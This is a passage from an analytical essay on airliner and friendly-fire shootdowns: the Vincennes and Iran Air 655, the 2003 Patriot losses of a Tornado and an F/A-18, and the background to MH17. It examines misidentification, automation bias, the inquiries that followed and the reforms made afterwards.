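Captain Rogers gave another explanation to Kristen Dotterway, an American air force officer writing a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. The thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), described in full the mix-up of track numbers that Cox later summarised.

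American and allied ships shared their radar pictures over a data link, and each ship had its own block of track numbers. Sides reported the airliner as 4131, a number from outside its block. Aegis replaced the Vincennes's own number for the airliner, 4474, with 4131 without alerting the operators. By coincidence, the destroyer USS Spruance then gave 4474 to an A-6, an American attack jet over the Gulf of Oman, and HMS Manchester passed that track to the Vincennes. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. In his account, an operator typed the number into a keypad instead of selecting the aircraft's symbol, and told him that 4474 was at 12,000 feet and descending at 459 knots.

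The inquiry rejected a mix-up because it found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. Rogers said that he had asked about 4474, so this finding does not really address his account.

Dotterway then tried to show that the false heights the crew remembered were the jet's. She took 18 recollections of the airliner's position from the inquiry, then removed those that seemed out of place, along with six that roughly matched the recorded climb. The heights in the remaining recollections fell over time along a fairly straight line, with a correlation of −0.84, where −1 would be a perfect line. When she added the jet's position, which the tapes had recorded when an operator briefly selected its track, the correlation strengthened to −0.90. She concluded that eight members of the crew had been looking at the wrong aircraft, and that stress had mattered less than Fogarty thought.

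The statistics are much weaker than they look. Once Dotterway removed the recollections that matched a climb, she was almost bound to find a descent in the rest. The line shows that the mistaken witnesses agreed with one another, but they would also have agreed if they had all been listening to the coordinator. One of the eight, a radar operator, had told the inquiry that he heard about the drop in height and that his console did not display height. The jet's position is no better evidence of a descent, because a single reading of 11,900 feet cannot show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending.

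Rogers's account is the only evidence for the conversation, and neither he nor Dotterway could name the operator who answered him. Rogers had an obvious interest in an explanation that put part of the blame on the computer. He also said the exchange took place when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but the inquiry found that he received correct heights until it was 15 miles away. *The Vicennes incident*, a later article from the same school, more cautiously treated the swapped numbers as one possible reason for the confusion.

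The best evidence for the theory is still the false speed that two men remembered, which fits the jet far better than the airliner. Even if nobody misread the jet's height, Dotterway had identified a real hazard. Without the captain's knowledge, Aegis had changed the track number of an aircraft he was deciding whether to shoot at.

### Whether the errors mattered

Admiral Crowe argued in his endorsement that none of the crew's mistakes had decided the outcome. Without the F-14 label, he wrote, the aircraft would still have been an unidentified track that the crew assumed to be hostile, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Without the Mode II reply, it could still have been an attacker sending a civil code. The false report of a descent puzzled Crowe most, but it first came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, and he doubted that it had been decisive. He blamed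 the circumstances, including the gun battle, the unanswered warnings and having less than five minutes to decide.

Crist, who had reviewed Fogarty's findings before Crowe did, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The timing cannot settle this disagreement, because Rogers fired soon after he heard that the aircraft was descending, but by then it had also nearly reached the distance at which he felt he could wait no longer.

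Crowe's argument is least convincing about the F-14 label, because the label also affected people outside the ship. Rear Admiral Less agreed to the engagement partly because the Vincennes had identified the aircraft as an F-14. If Rogers's ship had reported an unknown aircraft that was climbing and sending a civil code, Less might have asked more questions. The captain of Sides did not need the label removed to doubt the threat, because the track had not behaved like a combat aircraft, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *vincennes case study*.

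If Crowe was right, a crew that read every instrument correctly would probably have fired too, and preventing the error would have meant changing the default label, the rules and the decision to fight so close to an airport. If the false reports made the difference, getting the correct figures to Rogers would have been enough.

### What the large screens left out

Crowe defended the crew but was not satisfied with their equipment. When he and Defense Secretary Carlucci visited a mock-up of Aegis at Wallops Island, Virginia, they thought a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest.

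The four large screens on the Vincennes were each 42 inches square. Operators could attach a label of up to 24 characters, such as "F-14", to any track, but no setting showed changes in altitude. To detect a change, an officer had to find the altitude among a dozen or so other items on a small read-out and remember the previous figure.

Crowe proposed showing the word "ascending" or "descending" for a contact on the large screens. Fogarty asked the navy to consider displaying altitude there, and to find a way of making the IFF range gate follow whichever aircraft an operator had selected. The range-gate change would have removed the most likely cause of the Mode II error. Crowe's change would have put the word "ascending" in front of Rogers while the coordinator was shouting that the aircraft was descending. Rogers might still have missed it, since his air-warfare adviser had the correct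 height on his own console and did not look. But noticing a word on a screen you are already facing takes less effort than deciding to check what a trusted colleague says.

The display problem also qualifies Fogarty's verdict on Aegis. The sensors and computers had the correct height throughout, but the designers had not displayed it where the decision-maker would see it. "Human error" therefore accurately describes what happened on 3 July but only partly explains it.

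### The organisation and the radio

Crist saw a weakness in how Rogers had arranged his crew: putting an inexperienced officer in charge of coordinating air defence had removed a check on the operators' reports. Crowe replied that nobody in a battle can verify every piece of information, and that officers have to rely on their teams. But he too wanted a senior officer to confirm important reports, particularly one that changed the captain's understanding of the situation just as he was about to fire.

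Gene Rochlin, an American scholar of how organisations manage dangerous technology, considered more than what happened in the control room in his book *Trapped in the Net*. Ghasemi (2004) draws on the book in *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* and makes a similar argument. Commanders had sent a very sophisticated warship into a narrow sea full of civil traffic, where it had to fight some craft and spare others. They chose it because they thought it was the best equipped for quick and accurate judgements, although its designers had not built it for such a place. On this argument, the official finding that everybody had acted reasonably is a reason for concern, because if a crew can follow its orders sensibly and still kill 290 people, replacing the crew will not prevent another shootdown.

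The official documents support part of the organisational account. Fogarty acknowledged that the navy had designed its tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft mainly for the open ocean. Crowe's reason for sending an Aegis cruiser, however, was that no other American ship could defend so well against Iran's Silkworm missiles. The account also doesn't easily explain why the captain of USS Sides, who served under the same commanders in the same waters, judged the aircraft correctly. It explains why an error was likely in the Gulf better than why the Vincennes crew made it.

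ICAO's own inquiry found, according to Ghasemi's summary, that the Americans had sent their warnings on the wrong frequency and addressed them to an F-14 that did not exist. The complaint about the frequency is fair for the five military calls, though the Department of Defense timeline quotes only one of them as naming an F-14. Neither complaint fits the four calls on the civil distress frequency. The last of these, from the Sides, came within about a minute of the launch. Unlike the Vincennes's calls, it mentioned the civil code that the aircraft was sending, which a pilot could have checked against his own transponder.

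The airliner's pilot was talking to air traffic controllers in English, but nobody on the Vincennes was listening to their frequencies. A sailor listening in would have had much better evidence of who was in the aircraft than the radar screens provided.

### New procedures and the study of decisions under stress

Some remedies were simple. By early August 1988 the task force had issued a revised radio warning. Ghasemi writes that American warships in the area later received radios that operators could quickly tune to civil frequencies, and that the navy sought access to flight plans. Fogarty also suggested training crews for crowded skies, using exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners and send civil codes close to simulated attackers. He recommended no change to the rules of engagement.

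He also asked the navy to study how stress affects people who operate systems such as Aegis. The same year, five panellists representing the American Psychological Association testified on the subject to the House Armed Services Committee. The Office of Naval Research later sponsored a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which ran for most of the 1990s and worked on training and displays.

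Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) reported in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that the systems then in use served experienced officers poorly in tests involving tense peacekeeping missions near a coast. The researchers built a prototype display to support two ways of making decisions, recognising a familiar kind of situation and acting accordingly, or looking for the explanation that best accounts for the evidence. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes the display as intended for commanders who have to decide quickly from ambiguous information.

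Recognition and explanation had both failed on the Vincennes, where the crew identified the airliner as an F-14 too soon and then explained away the evidence against it. A display that only helped officers reach a conclusion faster could therefore do harm. A better display would also have to make contrary evidence harder to ignore.

The programme's last experiment was meant to test training and displays together. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, described the design in 1999. The experiment would compare eight teams using ordinary simulated consoles with eight teams that also had the new display and extra training. The 96 participants, in teams of six, were experienced officers at the navy's Surface Warfare Officers School. They filled the posts that had mattered on the Vincennes, including captain, identification supervisor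 and tactical information coordinator. Each team would work through four 30-minute air-defence scenarios set in the Persian Gulf.

The extra training took about five and a half hours. It began with a computer-based course on decision-making and a short workshop on teamwork. The team then ran two practice scenarios, replayed the difficult moments on the new display and discussed its mistakes. One problem they practised closely resembles the one near Bandar Abbas. The rules told crews to wait until an aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it, but near a coast the aircraft might be able to attack before then. The comparison teams ran the same two practice scenarios without the display, the course or the workshop.

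Johnston and her colleagues expected the trained teams to identify aircraft and respond to them faster and more accurately, share information better and feel less stress. Only four teams had finished when they wrote, so they had no comparison to report. They said earlier trials had shown benefits from the training and the display separately, but gave no figures for the size of either improvement. Most of the training experiments had used teams of three or five people, while the display trials had used pairs made up of a captain and a tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf.

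The final experiment compared two groups of eight teams, so only a fairly large difference would have stood out from chance. Even a good result would not have shown whether the display or the training had caused it. Five further teams had tried the display without the training, but the researchers had used them mainly to refine the procedure. Experts scored the teams on whether members took the expected steps at the right time, and Johnston and colleagues called getting the raters to agree a major challenge.

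For airliners, the larger limitation is that the experts scored skills such as timing and communication, which a team could improve while still shooting at as many harmless aircraft as before. To show that TADMUS reduced the danger to passengers, the researchers would have needed to count false alarms. They would also have needed to count misses, since a crew can avoid every false alarm by never firing.

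### The 1996 settlement

Eight days after the shootdown, the Reagan administration offered compensation to the victims' families, but not to any government. It called the payment ex gratia, meaning it accepted no legal duty to pay. It also placed responsibility on those who refused to end the Iran-Iraq war, particularly Iran. According to Time, few members of Congress at a committee hearing seemed sympathetic to the offer. Iran still held American hostages, and the committee's chairman, Les Aspin, said people were asking why the United States should pay.

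Iran took its case to the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the two governments settled on 22 February 1996. Ghasemi reports that the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed. The rate was $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. The payment was again ex gratia, and the United States denied responsibility and liability.

The settlement ended the case before the judges could rule on why the Vincennes had fired. By then the navy had decorated members of the crew. Ghasemi quotes a citation that praised one of the air-warfare officers for completing the firing procedure "quickly and precisely". The victims' families must have found that praise hard to reconcile with an accident. Iran accepted the money and still maintains that the attack was deliberate.

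## Patriot batteries shoot down allied jets in Iraq, 2003

Twice in eleven days in Iraq in 2003, the computer of a US Army Patriot battery labelled an allied jet as an incoming missile, soldiers accepted the label, and Patriot missiles destroyed the jet. Three airmen died. Between the two shootdowns, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to him. The mistakes in the shootdowns began with the computer, whereas on the Vincennes the crew misreported correct computer data. Neither jet shot down was an airliner, but the two shootdowns are the best documented cases in which a machine identified the target.

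### How Patriot labels a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a control station on a truck, where two soldiers sit at screens. Several batteries report to a battalion command post. As the radar follows an object, the computer compares its speed, height and path with stored patterns for different threats. A ballistic missile climbs and falls along a high arc, so the computer can estimate where it came from and where it will land. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's signals, so it comes down almost straight at the battery. The computer also treats a missing IFF reply as evidence of a missile, since missiles do not carry transponders. It then displays the object with the symbol of the threat it matches best.

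Operators therefore see a conclusion first. To see the measurements behind it, they have to select the track and request them.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode, Patriot's computer cannot fire without a person's consent. In automatic mode it can, and the operators have few chances to influence what it does. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes that one of the manufacturer's engineers told him they had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among aircraft of all kinds, where far more objects can be mistaken for a missile.

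When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. Early studies, some of them Hawley's, had found its rules too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning they failed in unusual or ambiguous situations. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic because Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to manage each step. Hawley writes that the Army came out of the war very confident in the system, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

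The Army had less reason for confidence in the Patriot than it thought. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, the system failed to intercept a Scud that hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, attributes the failure to a timing error that had built up in a Patriot computer left running too long without a restart. Specialists already had a fix, but they had not hurried to install it because they doubted anyone would leave the computer on for so long.

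In 2003 the Patriot batteries in Iraq and Kuwait had orders to defend against ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, they had no assigned role against aircraft but could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. A friendly jet was therefore in danger mainly if the computer classified it as a missile.

### The Tornado, 22 March

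At 2348Z on 22 March, the Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, the second of a pair. It was just under 18,000 feet and had begun to descend. The crew of a nearby Patriot battery, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track by IFF, got no reply, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

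The British board of inquiry found that the descending Tornado had met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). The programmers had based those criteria on the many such missiles available worldwide, which made them very broad. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. Nothing in this part of the system had malfunctioned. McCarthy later analysed the accident using a method based partly on the assumption that even highly reliable software can be unsafe (*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, MIT thesis, 2013).

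IFF failed on both the Tornado and the Patriot battery. The board concluded that the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. The ground crew had tested its encrypted Mode IV reply before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but there was no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The battery could query Mode IV but had not loaded the codes for Mode I, an unencrypted mode that every coalition aircraft was using. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though a power failure might have disabled the Tornado's Mode I as well.

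The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that the computer had fired by itself. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had a fuller picture of the traffic around them.

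A delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because its path was about to change and the computer would then probably have reclassified it. But instructors had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had trained them more on generic threats than on recognising false alarms. Waiting also seemed dangerous to the crew, because an anti-radiation missile would have been aimed at their own radar.

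The Tornado crew had followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base. The planners who wrote that procedure had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries. Aircraft without working IFF had a separate procedure, but the crew could use it only if they knew their IFF had failed.

The American and British investigations emphasized different causes. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence. The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot: its classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, isolation, and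 handling of IFF. The two findings are compatible, since a working Mode IV reply would have prevented the engagement. But the British list better explains why a single transponder failure, which should not be enough to kill a crew, led to the Tornado crew's deaths.

### The F-16, 24 March

On Monday 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said the pilot probably knew a missile radar was tracking him but may not have known whose it was. Coyle thought the pilot had done the right thing. Much like a missile crew, the pilot had clear evidence of a threat,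 poor evidence of who was behind it and very little time.

The published accounts do not include how the Patriot battery's system had labelled the F-16 or whether the jet's IFF was working. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reported that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If this is right, nobody was at the screens to stop a launch, and the mortar fire may also have saved the crew from the F-16's missile by driving them away from the controls. However, StrategyPage is a thin source for such an important claim.

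Patriot batteries mistakenly locked on to allied aircraft much more often than they shot them down. Benjamin Lambeth, an air power analyst quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, wrote that several allied crews had to release decoys, manoeuvre hard and call the radar control planes to get a Patriot to break its lock.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second check before any launch. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that the computer could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. Hawley points out that if the computer had already marked a track as a ballistic missile, an ordinary order to bring the launchers back to "ready" would now cause an immediate launch.

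False missiles had been appearing on Patriot screens for weeks. Riggs (2004) lived with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait before the invasion and reported on the problem for a Dallas television station in *Blue On Blue*. The radars showed friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles and, more often, showed missiles where there was nothing. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door of the battalion's operations centre and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had just nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice. A battery in Jordan had the same problem before the war, but according to an internal Army report, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

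Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk with a second jet. The jets were near Karbala, where intelligence officers had predicted heavy missile attacks with chemical warheads. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to its battalion command post, which entered the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's summary, which said that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident".

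The battalion could launch without asking a higher command. Riggs's sources told him that the second battery's screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery itself, and that the symbol looked more credible than any earlier false track. With seconds left, an officer at the command post ordered the battery to bring its launchers to ready. Hawley believes that the officer only wanted to prepare. The officer either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Two missiles launched, and White was killed. Central Command also found that soldiers had broken the procedure for obtaining launch status, but its published summary gave no details.

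The summary also did not explain how a jet could look like a much faster missile. According to Hawley, radar interference had produced a false track with no object on it, and the Patriot missile, which switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight, searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18. *Machine Failing* describes how the interference could arise. When several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false missile trajectory, which crews called a ghost track. If that happened here, the second battery's report was poor confirmation of the first, because the radars may have been producing the ghost track together while the soldiers treated the reports as separate observations.

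The explanation also affects what the crew could have discovered. According to Riggs, an operator could have pressed a tab to check whether the target was moving at a missile's speed or an aircraft's, but the missiles launched before anyone looked. That check would have revealed a jet mislabelled as a missile, but it might not have revealed a ghost, because the ghost's calculated speed could have matched a missile's. IFF might not have helped with a ghost either, and neither Hawley nor Riggs mentions a fault in White's transponder.

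Some evidence suggests that checking could work. About a hundred miles to the south, the crew of a third battery saw White's companion change from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile on their screen. They had orders to launch, but being further back gave them more time, and their officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. The next day, the crew of the battery that had shot White down saw 15 ballistic missiles on their screen at once. They had lost contact with their command post and were free to shoot, but by then their officers did not trust the system enough to do so.

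Riggs had left the battery before the shootdown and relied on unnamed Army sources for these events. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so nobody can check what people remember against what the radar measured, which the Vincennes inquiry could do.

The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer who had given the order, because he had not destroyed the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and relied on hindsight, and Central Command announced in December 2004 that nobody would face discipline. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, had responded to the shootdown by withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They launched no more missiles in that war, and fortunately Iraq fired none for them to intercept.

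### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board's task force studied Patriot's performance from August 2003 to June 2004 and identified three main shortfalls. First, Mode IV had worked very badly, as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was "puzzled" that nobody had found the will to fix it. Second, Patriot, Aegis, the Air Force's radar planes and other systems were supposed to share a picture of the sky but mostly did not, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and the Army had trained operators to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, a ratio the task force rounded to 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

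Friendly flights so outnumbered missiles that even a very accurate classifier would often be wrong when it reported a missile. Suppose the computer mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile. In 41,000 flights it would report about four false missiles beside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the missiles on the screens would be friendly aircraft. If it mistook one flight in 1,000, it would still classify 99.9 per cent of friendly aircraft correctly, but it would report 41 false missiles, and a crew that fired at every reported missile would be firing at friendly aircraft more than four times in five.

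The record in Iraq fits this arithmetic. Two of the 11 targets that American Patriot units fired at were allied jets, although two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is only about one in 20,000. (*Machine Failing* puts the share of targets at three in 12 because it includes the F-16, at which Patriot never fired.) The record is worse for anti-radiation missiles, because the only target that Patriot crews engaged as one was the Tornado.

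The ratio is a rough guide, since many flights never came near a Patriot battery and others passed several. The task force estimated that the 60 deployed batteries had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft, so even very unlikely failures could be expected. It recommended fixing Mode IV, giving returning aircraft safe corridors, and changing the software, displays and training to give operators more control.

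### Crews who supervised the machine

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried about what he saw as their absolute trust in the machine. Hawley's answer, in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), put most of the blame on earlier causes rather than on the crews.

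He argues that the designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, paying little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could perform them. Operational tests then showed that Patriot sometimes mislabelled tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, and the information never reached the training courses. Crews went on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

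The crews' training did not equip them to find out otherwise. It consisted largely of drills, taught much like setting up the equipment, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in the key posts. The Army's own board of inquiry considered Patriot too lethal for crews trained "to such a limited standard". Hawley diagnosed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. Psychologists have also studied this bias in the laboratory. Hawley later wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, regardless of the rules on human control.

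The Tornado is Hawley's best case, because the British board independently reached a similar view of the training. He had also made the argument in advance, in a 1992 paper warning the Army about relying on automatic mode. After the war, one of the Army's technical investigators told him that he had predicted everything in that paper. That is impressive, but Hawley is our only source for the compliment, and he concedes that his field can predict the kind of error much better than how often it will occur.

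*Machine Failing* argues that better crews would probably not have changed much, because IFF was unreliable and even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer. It blames the Army's procurement process, in which Raytheon's developers heard from the soldiers who would use the system only when the design was nearly finished and too expensive to change. Hawley makes the same criticism of procurement but disagrees about how much training could have achieved despite it. The third battery's crew held fire on White's companion, which supports Hawley's view, but they also had the extra time that *Machine Failing* says crews elsewhere lacked.

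Crews often did decline to follow the computer, which is a more awkward fact for both. Riggs wrote of hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. Some must have vanished by themselves or pointed at nothing worth defending, but crews evidently did not fire at every missile the computer showed them. Human supervision may have prevented many more shootdowns than it allowed, but nobody counted the ones it prevented.

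Training can also do only so much if Hawley is right that people are very poor at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in correctly. He thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect them to do this reliably, and by 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for such a job. He still wanted to keep automatic mode, because crews could not keep up with a large volley of ballistic missiles without it. He wanted users to learn by experience where they could trust the system, which is sensible advice but hard to follow when failures are rare and trainers cannot reproduce them.

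### Real missiles and repairable faults

The Army told its critics that Patriot had done its job. Crews intercepted all nine ballistic missiles they engaged and "undoubtedly saved many lives", according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). The Defense Science Board counted eight of the intercepts as successes and the ninth as a probable success, but it agreed that none of those missiles did any damage. Patriot crews did not engage six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land, according to an American spokeswoman cited in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The computer seems to have judged the paths of real missiles well.

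Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, was less impressed. She noted in *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) that the missiles Iraq fired were slower than the Scuds of 1991, and that Patriot had not coped with two low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board accepted that the ballistic missiles were slow but thought their short range still made them fairly demanding targets.

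The intercepts are a serious argument for a high degree of automation against ballistic missiles. One Scud had killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran, so stopping nine missiles could easily have saved more lives than the three lost to Patriot fire. But the intercepts don't justify the very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which produced only one mistaken engagement and no correct ones in the whole war.

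The second part of the reply is that engineers could repair the faults. This is convincing for the Tornado, since the British board was certain that a Mode IV reply would have prevented the engagement. But airliners carry no encrypted military transponder, so a perfect Mode IV would make allied jets safer without protecting airliners. Better classification software would help airliners more, because it would be less likely to mistake a descending aircraft for a missile.

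### What changed, and whether it worked

The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure would set off a cockpit warning. By May 2004 the Ministry of Defence was carrying out the recommendations.

The US Army gave Patriot battalions a satellite radio link to the headquarters that authorised engagements, and improved the software that classified objects and matched tracks from different radars. It also added a control called Weapon Safe, described in Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When Weapon Safe is on, the computer cannot fire at a track until an operator explicitly agrees. This gave commanders the chance to check a track before firing, which they had wanted in March 2003, without the danger of keeping launchers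 on standby.

Training changed less. Instructors added situations like those of 2003 and began teaching crews how to question the computer's labels. Hawley's team tested a teaching method called deliberate practice on soldiers from a Patriot unit, with military experts as instructors, and reported good results. The Army let units buy the extra training equipment but did not adopt the teaching method, which Hawley considered more important. It also did not keep soldiers in their posts long enough to become expert.

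The later evidence is discouraging. Sources told Riggs in early 2004 that false missile tracks were still appearing in exercises at Fort Bliss in Texas. Some years later the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, Michael Gilmore, concluded from a trial of newer software that operating Patriot took more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Testers try to provoke failures, so this does not mean that the changes achieved nothing. But showing that they worked would require error rates from before and after the changes, and none of these accounts gives them.

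Combat experience cannot settle the matter either. When Hawley wrote in 2017, the Air Force still had to approve every Patriot shot, so a long period without another mistake might be due more to that restriction than to the software or the crews. Norsk luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026) compares the losses of 2003 with the three American F-15Es that Kuwait shot down in March 2026, but the Kuwaiti incident does not test the US Army's reforms because US Army crews did not fire. The restriction also carries a risk, because a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission.

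## Malaysia Airlines MH17, July 2014

On 17 July 2014 a surface-to-air missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, a Boeing 777 flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur, over eastern Ukraine. All 283 passengers and 15 crew died. Two courts have concluded that whoever fired the missile probably took the airliner for a military aircraft. But investigators have never established who was in the launcher or what its screens displayed, so this mistake is much harder to explain than those of the Vincennes and Patriot crews.

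### What one launcher can see

The weapon was a Buk, a Soviet-designed missile system carried on tracked vehicles. A battalion normally has eleven of them, according to the Joint Investigation Team's *Transcript of press conference JIT MH17 on 8 February 2023* (2023): a command vehicle, a radar vehicle that searches the sky, three launchers without radar and six launchers with a radar of their own. A launcher with its own radar is a TELAR, short for transporter erector launcher and radar. It usually has a crew of four, and only the commander may launch a missile. (The team, which ran the criminal investigation, brought together investigators from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine.)

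The TELAR's radar follows a target and guides a missile to it. *The Buk and MH17*, by the defence blogger Corporal Frisk (2014), points out that it cannot search all round for new targets. It does let the launcher keep fighting if the enemy knocks out the search radar, though the website Weapons and Warfare describes operating this way as a last resort. The screen shows targets within range, and the operator can order the system to lock on to one, illuminate it with radar and shoot. A crew operating without the search radar vehicle lacks two of its safeguards: a fuller IFF system, which had probably been modernised to civilian standards, and a mode that tries to recognise the type of aircraft from its radar echo.

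The day after the crash, Michael Pietrucha, an aviation expert cited in the Kyiv Post's *Buk is powerful flawed weapon*, said that a lone TELAR almost certainly could not read an airliner's transponder. The Dutch government later told the European Court of Human Rights that the launcher's radar could positively identify only its own side's military aircraft, as "friend". Everything else, including airliners, appeared as "foe". Russia never disputed this, and the court accepted it in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025).

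One likely reason is that Russian IFF and civil transponders use different frequencies. Parol, the standard Russian system, transmits at 1,532 megahertz and receives replies at 1,458 and 1,470, according to Armada International's *Russian IADS Redux Part-5* (2023), while the civil system uses 1,030 and 1,090. An airliner therefore sends Parol no reply, and neither does an enemy aircraft with its transponder off. The article does not establish whether this launcher carried Parol.

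"Foe" meant only that no friendly reply had arrived. An airliner and a Ukrainian bomber would both get that label every time, so it could not help to tell them apart. If nine in ten aircraft at a given height were airliners, nine in ten of the "foes" at that height were airliners too. The radar's measurements of the target's position and movement would have helped to rule out a helicopter or a low-flying attack jet, but they would have been much less useful for distinguishing an airliner from a large military transport at cruising height.

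Air Power Australia's *9K37 Buk* lists an electro-optical tracker, in effect a camera, among the equipment of this version of the launcher. It was another possible way to identify the target, but nobody has established whether the crew looked through it or could have recognised an airliner at that distance.

A Buk crew needs about five minutes to get the launcher ready to fire and about another five to pack up and leave. The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) describes a set firing procedure in which the crew identifies a target, checks it and decides whether to shoot, and can still abandon the attack if they recognise a civil aircraft. The court concluded that nobody fires a Buk by accident or on impulse. This is persuasive evidence that firing is deliberate, but a crew can follow every step correctly without learning whether the target is an airliner.

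### Why the separatists wanted a Buk

The Ukrainian army had been fighting armed separatists of the self-proclaimed Donetsk People's Republic since April 2014. The Dutch judges found that Russia had overall control of the republic from mid-May. In early June Igor Girkin, a former Russian security officer who was the separatists' defence minister, asked the Russian-backed leader of Crimea for "decent anti-aircraft systems with trained personnel".

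The separatists had already shot down several Ukrainian aircraft and helicopters. After they brought down a large military transport plane, the Ukrainian armed forces began flying higher, and the separatists needed missiles that could reach them. In the second half of June, Russian officials took a request for heavier air defences to a meeting at the president's office in Moscow. The Joint Investigation Team found strong indications that President Putin approved the request, but did not establish whether it mentioned a Buk specifically.

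By mid-July the separatists were trying to open a corridor south of the town of Snizhne to the Russian border. On 16 July they suffered heavy losses and had no adequate defence against air strikes. Prosecutors later quoted in court an intercepted telephone call in which a speaker called a Buk their only hope (DutchNews.nl, 2021).

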